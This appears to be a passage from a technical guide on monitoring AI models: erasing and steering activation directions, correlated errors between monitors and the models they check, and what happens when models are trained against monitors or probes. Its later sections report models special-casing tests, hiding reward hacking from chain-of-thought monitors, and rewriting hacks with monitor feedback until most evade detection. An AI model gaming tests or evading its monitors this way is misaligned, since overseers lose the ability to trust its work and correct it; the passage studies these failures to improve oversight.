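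In the two-activation example used for training probes, x₁ averaged 1 in bad runs and 0 in good ones, x₂ averaged 0 in both, and their covariance within each group was 0.8. Projecting out the difference of means sets x₁ to zero in every run. With equal numbers of good and bad runs, LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.5 + 0.8·x₂. The new value averages 0.5 in both groups, so the means no longer separate them, but it keeps the 64% of x₁'s within-group variance that x₂ can predict.

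LEACE can leave information in activations that a nonlinear function can extract. Suppose an activation is always 0 in honest runs and is +1 or −1 equally often in deceptive ones. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation separates the two groups perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could still use such information.

In the original tests, removing gender from a language model's representations of short biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting people's professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced a measure of the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited data, the gap rose to 0.158, so the new classifier was using related information in other ways.

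Another test erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. A seven-billion-parameter model's prediction error more than doubled, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24. Much of that method's extra damage was avoidable, but even a very precise edit will harm a model's performance if it removes information the model depends on.

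### Properties that occur together

A further limit appears when the unwanted property is more common in some kinds of wanted work. Suppose that 60% of special-cased runs involve hard problems, compared with 20% of honest runs. Even if special-casing itself left no trace, the average activations of the two groups would differ by

(0.6 − 0.2) × (average for hard problems − average for easy problems)

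LEACE has to make this difference zero, which it can only do by removing the difference between hard and easy problems. The model would then lose information about difficulty, and the edit would have done nothing about special-casing.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. When the wanted and unwanted properties are associated, an edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each category of the wanted property also destroys the linear signal for that property. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the wanted property was a collapsed lung and the unwanted one was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A modified version that equalises the averages only within each diagnosis recovered most of the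 diagnostic accuracy lost under LEACE and left a similar amount of information about the tube.

This result also affects how to test an erasure. A linear probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, just as a regression-corrected reward always has zero correlation with length. He and colleagues therefore recommend training new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on fresh data and testing them separately within each wanted category.

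### Steering with persona vectors

Instead of removing everything along a direction, a developer can add or subtract a fixed amount of it:

new h = h + αv

This is called steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which apply this idea to character traits. An automated procedure takes a description of a trait in ordinary language, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts the average without it from the average with it. The resulting vector can be used to monitor new answers, by measuring how far they lie along it, and to suppress a trait that appeared during further training.

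Steering shifts activations by the same amount however strongly the trait is present. With α = −2, a run whose activation along v is 2 ends at 0, but one that starts at 0 ends at −2. If v represents sycophancy, the second shift could turn an ordinary answer into one that contradicts the user for no reason.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures how contrastive activation addition, a steering method that also gets its directions from contrasting examples, affects general ability. It searches for the settings that change behaviour the most while keeping the loss of ability within a fixed limit. Changes in behaviour on validation data correlated strongly with those on new data (0.945). But only 37.5% of the steering settings still met both the behaviour and ability requirements when the limit was a 1% loss, compared with 72.7% at 3%. Settings that passed could still damage abilities that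 the benchmarks did not cover, and their effects carried over unevenly to free-form writing.

Steering one trait can also change other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that these side effects are systematic but not symmetrical, so steering one trait may change a second even if steering the second doesn't change the first. How much a behaviour changes depends largely on that behaviour, while the direction of the change depends on both the behaviour and the trait being steered. A developer can therefore start by checking the behaviours that change easily, whichever trait they are steering.

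### Adaptive Activation Cancellation

In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of noise cancelling directly to hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were fact. They treat the activations as a sum of factual content and interference, and try to subtract the interference while the model is writing.

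They first train a probe on each layer to separate true answers from false ones, and choose the layer where it works best. From that layer they take the 50 activations with the largest positive weights, meaning those that most raise the probe's estimate that an answer is false. The normal limit for each activation is the level that it exceeds in only 20% of true answers. During generation, whenever the probe's score c is above 0.45, the software reduces every activation that is over its limit:

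new activation = activation − 0.9 × c × (activation − limit)

With a limit of 1, an activation of 2 and a probe score of 0.8, the new value is 1.28.

The tests used OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B, which have about 0.16, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Classification accuracy on 150 held-out examples rose by 2.0, 0.7 and 0.7 percentage points, which is three more correct classifications for OPT and one more for each of the others. The reported "hallucination rate" rose from 71% to 79% for OPT and from 81% to 86% for Llama, but the paper's list of metrics does not define it. It may be the share of false answers that the probe recognises. In that case a rise is good, but neither the accuracy nor the hallucination rate shows that the models wrote fewer falsehoods.

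In a more direct test, each model had to choose the true answer to each of 100 questions. Llama's score rose from 29 to 33, while Phi's fell from 29 to 28 and OPT's from 24 to 23. Yocam and colleagues discounted the two declines because those models were close to chance, but Phi had the same starting score as Llama. An existing method that compares predictions from early and late layers raised Llama's score by eight.

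The side effects look very small. The models' prediction error on encyclopedia text was unchanged to four significant figures, and their scores on 100 general knowledge questions changed by at most one point. This may be because the software rarely intervened on such text, since it acts only when the probe's score is high. These tests on unrelated text do not show that the method is safe for true answers that the probe mistakes for false ones.

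Unlike a noise canceller, the method takes its reference signal from 50 of the same activations that carry the correct answer. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent reference. The method also does not minimise output power as a noise canceller does, because the probe weights and the factor of 0.9 stay fixed during generation.

The paper's measurements suggest substantial leakage. When the method ran in Llama, the probe's average score fell by 0.050 on false answers and 0.037 on true ones. In Phi, it fell by about 0.034 on both. In OPT, the score on false answers rose slightly. The paper's headline figure, a 5.9 times larger effect on false answers than on true ones, comes from a different test, which applied the correction to stored activations. None of the versions that edited activations after the fact improved accuracy.

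A better test would start with questions the model answers correctly and count how many it gets wrong with the correction switched on. The evidence for subtracting hallucinations this way is weak until someone runs that test on larger models, although the probes detect hallucinations fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90.

### When to subtract and when to flag

Subtraction makes most sense when the unwanted part is present in nearly every case, varies in size and can be measured with quality held constant. Length bias in rewards meets these conditions fairly well, because anyone can pad an answer and measure how its score changes. Flagging is better for special-casing, because lowering the score of a program that consists of a lookup table does not make the program useful, and someone has to reject it.

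The base rate matters as well. If 100 of a million conversations are bad and steering makes 1% of good answers worse, steering every conversation would worsen about 10,000 answers to fix at most 100. If a probe only flags conversations for review, its false alarms take up reviewers' time but leave the good answers unchanged. A compromise is to steer only when a probe fires, as Adaptive Activation Cancellation does. With a false alarm rate of 1%, this would steer about 10,000 good conversations, and about 100 of them would get worse if steering still harmed 1%.

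Projection also interferes with monitoring. Once it removes a direction, a probe that reads that direction gives every run the same score and can no longer flag a problem. A developer who wants to both remove a direction and monitor it should record the probe's score before the removal.

The following measurements can reveal that a subtraction has gone wrong.

| Measurement | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
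| Scores for the same answer at different lengths | The padded version now scores lower than the concise one |
| Correlation with length within each prompt | It is clearly negative, even if the overall correlation is zero |
| Tasks that the system did correctly before | Some now fail |
| Answers after best-of-N selection or a short training run | Correctness falls, or confidence or sycophancy rises |
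| New classifiers on fresh data, within each wanted category | They can still detect the erased property |
| The same edit with a random direction | It does as much damage, so the harm comes from disturbing the network at all |

Tasks the system did correctly before are usually the easiest place to start, because the developer already has the answers. They should include work that resembles the unwanted behaviour, such as answers that need to be long, because overestimating the unwanted part does the most harm there.

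## Measuring how often the monitor and the model are wrong together

Suppose a historian asks the coding agent for a function that gives the weekday of any date, without mentioning that the Gregorian calendar only began to replace the Julian one in 1582. The agent applies the Gregorian rules to every date, and a second language model that reviews the code makes the same mistake and approves it. The function gives the wrong weekdays for 1400, but nobody checks it further because the two models agree.

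A monitor helps only with mistakes that it does not share with the model. A high detection rate on other people's mistakes is weak evidence that the monitor will catch the model's. Similarly, extra stages in a cascade add little if they miss the same cases.

### The joint error rate

Suppose two readers judge the same claims, with error rates p₁ and p₂. Record each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the two records. The definition of correlation then gives

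joint error rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The error rates also set limits on the total:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint error rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The monitor and the model can't share more errors than the more accurate of the two makes. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, they must share some errors.

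*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of one reader that is wrong about 10% of claims and another that is wrong about 5%. The last column of the table shows the share of the better reader's errors that the other reader contradicts.

| Correlation | Joint error rate | Better reader's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
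| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69, the maximum | 5% | 0% |

Each reader's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so a developer who knows only the two error rates cannot tell whether the second reader exposes nearly all of the better reader's errors or none of them.

Errors can be correlated even when the readers have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, and that each reader errs on 41% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. Even if their errors on any given case are independent, they err together on 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.7% of all cases. Multiplying the overall rates would predict 0.25%. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, and it comes entirely from differences in difficulty.

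### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the finished programs vote on each result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) examined whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on one million inputs.

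The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their later response to critics, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, shows how much shared failures reduced the benefit of voting. Groups of three programs voting together failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. A group fails when at least two of its members do, so independent failures would have given a rate of at most about 1.5 in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, compared with over 400 if the programs had failed independently.

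The critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of the method, argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Many of the faults that made programs fail together in their experiment looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

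*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification and five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

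Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion but do not necessarily eliminate it. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

### Language models with similar mistakes

Two large studies in 2025 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

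These percentages cover only the cases where both models are wrong and do not measure how common those cases are. They still matter for oversight because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge cannot recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

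Raw agreement exaggerates how alike accurate models are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. For two models that are right half of the time, the figure is 50%. One correction is

adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two 90% models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their adjusted agreement is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. By this measure too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

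They also tested nine models as judges and found that all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes to which a panel of k judges is equivalent is

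effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. In other words, averaging the nine judges reduces random error about as much as averaging two independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a developer needs labels to identify the best judge. Asking the judges to reason before voting raised the correlation to 0.456.

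Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity does not explain the whole result. The panel was worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the better answer is known.

### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so probes might share fewer errors than written verdicts do. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, two kinds of reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. Not every pair of models was tested on every dataset, so the study covered 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

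For each claim, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also trained probes on the model's final-layer activations. They then measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both methods classified as true.

With their normal thresholds, the models' answers had a false agreement rate of 30.2%, partly because the models answered "Yes" too readily. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table splits the resulting rates into the two terms of the joint error formula.

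| Reader | False agreement | Expected if independent | Added by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to difference-of-means probes | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Difference-of-means probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Logistic probes | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the independence term, which means the probes shared fewer errors mainly because they made fewer errors overall. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the difference-of-means probes and 0.25 for the matching answers. The difference-of-means probes reduced false agreement on common misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2% but made no difference on simple facts.

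The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled claims, while the models had no training for the task. Training both probes on the same claims could also have made their errors more alike. When the researchers trained each probe in a pair on a different half of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for the others. False agreement did not change in either case.

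Pairing models from different families had little effect on false agreement. With difference-of-means probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The rise came partly from two families that contained only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. The other probes still showed a rise of about one percentage point, which disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

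The experiment covers only fixed claims that neither model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work, as a monitor usually does.

### A lower bound without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without labels, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A reader that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two readers that both accept the pair have accepted the same falsehood. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

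Suppose two readers judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim. The floor misses these four because each reader's answers are consistent and, without labels, look the same as correct ones. It would also miss any pair in which both readers accept the false claim but only one also accepts the true claim.

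The unlabelled verdicts are not enough to recover these missing errors without extra assumptions. If both readers accept only the first claim in a pair, their verdicts are the same whether that claim is true and they are both right, or it is false and they are both wrong. The only guaranteed upper bound on the rate of shared errors is therefore the share of pairs in which both readers accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

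How much the floor reveals depends on how consistent the readers are. It accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement between models' answers, depending on the dataset, before the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and 30% to 78% afterwards. For probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. The 5% came from a reading comprehension dataset where 73% of the false agreements were pairs that both probes had backwards. A low floor is therefore not evidence that shared errors are rare, because two readers that never contradict themselves have a floor of zero however often they are wrong.

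A developer could apply the same method to the weekday function by asking each reader in one conversation whether the function is correct for every valid date, and in another whether it is wrong for at least one. The two claims must be exact opposites. If both could be true, a reader could accept both without making a mistake, and the floor would be too high.

The floor shows that shared errors exist but doesn't identify most of them. A developer can find more by reviewing the accepted claims where the less confident of the two probes is closest to its threshold. With logistic probes, ranking claims this way separated shared errors from correct agreement with an AUROC of 0.77. A detector trained on labelled shared errors from other datasets reached only 0.66. Gorbett and colleagues also found that a detector using one model's activations worked as well as one using both, and that probes trained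 simply to recognise truth did better, with an AUROC of 0.90.

### Measuring independence with labels

The calculation changes slightly when a monitor checks a model's own work, because the monitor can only miss a fault if the model has made one. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing how often the monitor misses the model's own faults with how often it misses faults from elsewhere:

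ratio = miss rate on the model's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

If the monitor's errors are independent of the model's, the ratio should be 1. A higher ratio suggests that the monitor shares the model's blind spots. To measure the ratio, the developer fixes the monitor's threshold and collects faulty runs by the agent, along with faulty programs produced by people or unrelated software. The labels should come from held-back tests or careful human review. Another language model may make the same mistakes as the agent and the monitor, and would then label the worst shared errors as correct work.

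The developer then calculates the ratio separately for each type of fault. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Type of fault | Agent's own faults missed | Planted faults missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased tests | 12 of 80 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Misread instructions | 36 of 60 | 20 of 100 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| Both types together | 48 of 140 | 30 of 200 | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.4 |

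The combined ratio hides the difference between the two types. The monitor clearly shares the agent's misreadings, but the special-casing data are compatible with both independence and a threefold difference. More examples of special-casing would narrow that interval.

The bootstrap is one way to estimate such intervals. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. It does this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If several runs come from the same programming task, the software should draw whole tasks rather than single runs, because runs of one task tend to share faults.

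The ratio can be high even if the monitor and the agent have no blind spot in common, because the monitor will miss fewer of the planted faults if they are cruder than the agent's own. The developer should therefore match the two groups for difficulty, for example by how long a person needs to find each fault. Ghanem's article reports no experiment, so nobody has yet shown how well this ratio predicts failures in practice.

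When two monitors judge the same faulty runs, the developer can count the runs both miss and compare that count with the number expected from their separate miss rates. In both cases the developer needs to repeat the measurement after every change to the model or the monitor, because new training can change which faults the model makes, and training against the monitor's score can create new shared errors.

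A labelled test set cannot rule out very rare shared errors. Showing with 95% confidence that their rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases with no shared errors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for this reason, experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. They also argue that independence should not be treated as self-evident.

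### Choosing a remedy

The joint error formula can help a developer decide whether to look for a more accurate or a more independent monitor. Suppose two readers have the same error rate and a correlation of 0.3.

| Error rate of each reader | Joint error rate | After halving both error rates | After halving the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 0.31% | 0.15% | 0.16% |

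When the readers often make mistakes, accuracy matters more than independence, which is consistent with what Gorbett and colleagues found for probes with error rates of around 20%. At an error rate of 1%, correlation accounts for almost all of the overlap in errors, and halving the correlation helps about as much as halving both error rates. The finding may therefore not hold for monitors that are much more accurate than those probes.

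Improving a reader can also raise the correlation. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two classifiers that rated the severity of 82,332 network security alerts. One combined many decision trees, and the other looked up the most similar past alerts. Their error rates were 19.3% and 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of alerts, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.61 despite the different methods, perhaps because both used the same 30 measurements and training data.

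An improved version of the first classifier was 0.5 percentage points more accurate, but the correlation between the two classifiers rose from 0.58 to 0.61 and they disagreed less often. The combined system used the more severe rating whenever they disagreed, so it made fewer corrections, and the share of alerts rated too low rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. A developer should therefore test the combined system after improving one part.

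Choosing a model from a different family is easy but doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. The three most highly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Companies train on much of the same public text and code, so a model from another company may add little independent information.

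Other kinds of evidence are more promising for a coding agent. Held-back tests, a log of file changes or a program that checks for memory errors can catch a fault without sharing the assumptions that a language model learned in training. Ghanem recommends such tools where they exist, but each covers only certain kinds of fault. A memory checker cannot detect that a program solves the wrong problem. A person's judgement can also serve as evidence, provided they record it before seeing the monitor's verdict.

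None of these tools would catch the calendar mistake if the person who wrote the held-back tests had also assumed the Gregorian calendar. The historian has to state which calendar the function should use, or check some of its answers against dated documents from the period.

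## When the model is trained or selected using the monitor

A monitor that catches most special-casing today may catch little of it after the next round of training. The risk is greatest when the monitor's score is part of the reward, because training then favours whatever lowers the score. This push towards lower scores, called training pressure, also arises when developers use the score to choose between models.

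### How training lowers the score

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing the visible tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags the run as special-casing. If its program passes the tests, the agent scores 1 when the program is honest, 0 when it is special-cased and flagged, and 1 when it is special-cased and the monitor misses it. Training therefore encourages both honest solutions and special-casing that the monitor misses.

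The table shows the result for two imaginary agents, calculated with the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, which weights each starting probability by exp(reward / β). Here β = 0.25.

| Kind of run | Agent A before | Agent A after | Agent B before | Agent B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 20% | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| Honest, fails | 20% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Special-cased, flagged | 55% | 4% | 55% | 4% |
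| Special-cased, missed | 5% | 19% | 20% | 76% |

For both agents, the monitor flags 55% of runs before training and 4% afterwards. But agent A's rate of special-casing falls from 60% to 23% of runs, while agent B's rises from 75% to 80%. A developer who sees only the monitor's score cannot tell whether special-casing fell or rose.

The monitor's detection rate also falls in both cases, from 92% to 17% for agent A and from 73% to 5% for agent B, because training removes the shortcuts the monitor can detect and keeps the others. The detection rate measured before training therefore no longer applies, even when training improves the agent.

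Training can also lower a probe's score without changing what the model does, because it can alter the activations behind a piece of text while leaving the text the same. The score from a monitor that reads text changes only if the text does.

### Selecting a model and training it

Using a monitor to choose between finished models is safer than training against it. Matt MacDermott showed why in a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose that 10% of the models a developer could produce are aligned, meaning they pursue what their developers intend, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones.

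Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are aligned, and 90 of those pass the test. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every failing model until it passes, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, all 1,000 pass but only about 100 are aligned. A passing model then has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment.

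The same calculation in odds separates the two things that training can change:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

With selection, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so the odds among models that pass are even. Training against the test pushes the ratio of pass rates towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test by making some models aligned. In the example, 810 misaligned models fail at first, and training would have to align about half of them to match the 50% that selection achieves. Whether it can depends on the test and the training method, so selection is not always better.

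Selection is also expensive. Only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one large training run may have to repair the model it has.

Repeatedly selecting models with one test also weakens the evidence, because each failure is evidence that the training method is worse than the developer thought. Suppose the developer considers it equally likely that the method produces aligned models 19% of the time or 1% of the time. If the first model tested passes, the probability that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the probability is only about 25%. The developer should therefore record how many candidates failed before one passed.

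If the developer also adjusts each new attempt in response to the test, selection starts to resemble training. Anthropic tested a version of this on the monitor it uses to detect reward hacking during training. It gave Claude Mythos Preview transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After a single rewrite, every hack still scored above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor, but the results show that repeated feedback can make a monitor much easier to evade.

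### Rewarding clean reasoning text

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) is the best-known demonstration of training pressure. Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while another language model read its chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. When they made the monitor's assessment part of the reward, the model learned to keep hacking without making it obvious in its reasoning.

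Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately produced a similar result so that they could try to repair it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pass a set of visible tests while avoiding flags from a monitor that read its reasoning, then picked a version that hid its failures especially often. On new problems, 86.3% of this model's programs were hacks, meaning that they passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other programs, so it was slightly less likely to flag a hack than another program. Because the researchers chose an extreme version, these figures describe a severe case rather than a typical one.

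Leaving the reasoning out of the reward avoids giving the model this particular incentive to hide its thoughts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that training then favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. Such reasoning is also likely to contain information about the answer.

### Training against probes

Results for probes are more mixed. FAR AI, a non-profit research group, published studies of training against lie detectors in 2025 and against deception probes in 2026. Both show that this training can teach a model to evade the detector instead of behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) summarises the outcome as depending on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm, and how strongly training kept the model near its starting point.

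The two imaginary agents suggest why the detector's quality matters. Agent A became more honest because it could already solve many tasks and its monitor initially missed few shortcuts. Agent B's missed shortcuts outnumbered its honest successes, so training mostly reinforced the shortcuts. Strongly constraining the model to stay close to its starting point also helps, by limiting how far training can move it towards behaviour that the detector misses.

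The September 2026 study of probe training, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compared two ways of using a probe. It started with two small models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations for each token, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. A penalty limited changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

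In some runs, the probe stayed frozen. Its training loss fell to zero, so the probe no longer detected the problem, but an automatic rating of harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. In other runs, the researchers kept updating the probe using the current model's activations on the original labelled examples, and this did make the answers less harmful.

However, the improved models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. A probe's score can be used to train a model to avoid certain answers, but it doesn't show what a good answer looks like.

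The results for honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts that pressed it to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that it had to satisfy all at once. Its answers stayed coherent and its general abilities did not suffer. The two improved scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version of each model.

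To find out whether training had destroyed the signal, they trained new probes from scratch on the finished models. These had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. This is good evidence that training on activations doesn't always make them unreadable. It is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the remaining lies, because the main test used labelled examples from the same source as the probes' training data. A probe may classify those examples correctly but miss the dishonest answers that survived training.

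A developer who trains against a frozen probe can still use a new one as a fairly independent check, although the training may achieve little. Updating the probe continuously makes the training more effective, but it exposes the model to a long series of probes much like the one the developer would later use for the check.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues took a different approach in October 2026. Instead of rewarding reasoning that a monitor likes, they rewarded reasoning that helps to predict the output. For each task, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for one of them is

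reward = log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output over all the pieces of reasoning)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would say nothing specific about it and the reward would be 0.

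This calculation doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a monitor would flag. Training focuses on the less informative pieces of reasoning. A further constraint limits how much training can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without it, a model could raise its reward by giving familiar phrases meanings that no outside reader would understand.

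The table shows what happened when the researchers applied this training to the model that had learned to hide its hacks.

| Further training | Programs that are hacks | Programs that are correct | Hacks caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informative reasoning, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
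| Informative reasoning with constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, the monitor caught over half of the hacks but raised false alarms on a fifth of the other programs. Because hacks had become rare, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. With the constraint, more than three-quarters would be real, and the model wrote more than twice as many correct programs, but the monitor missed over 60% of the remaining hacks. Longer reasoning alone helped very little.

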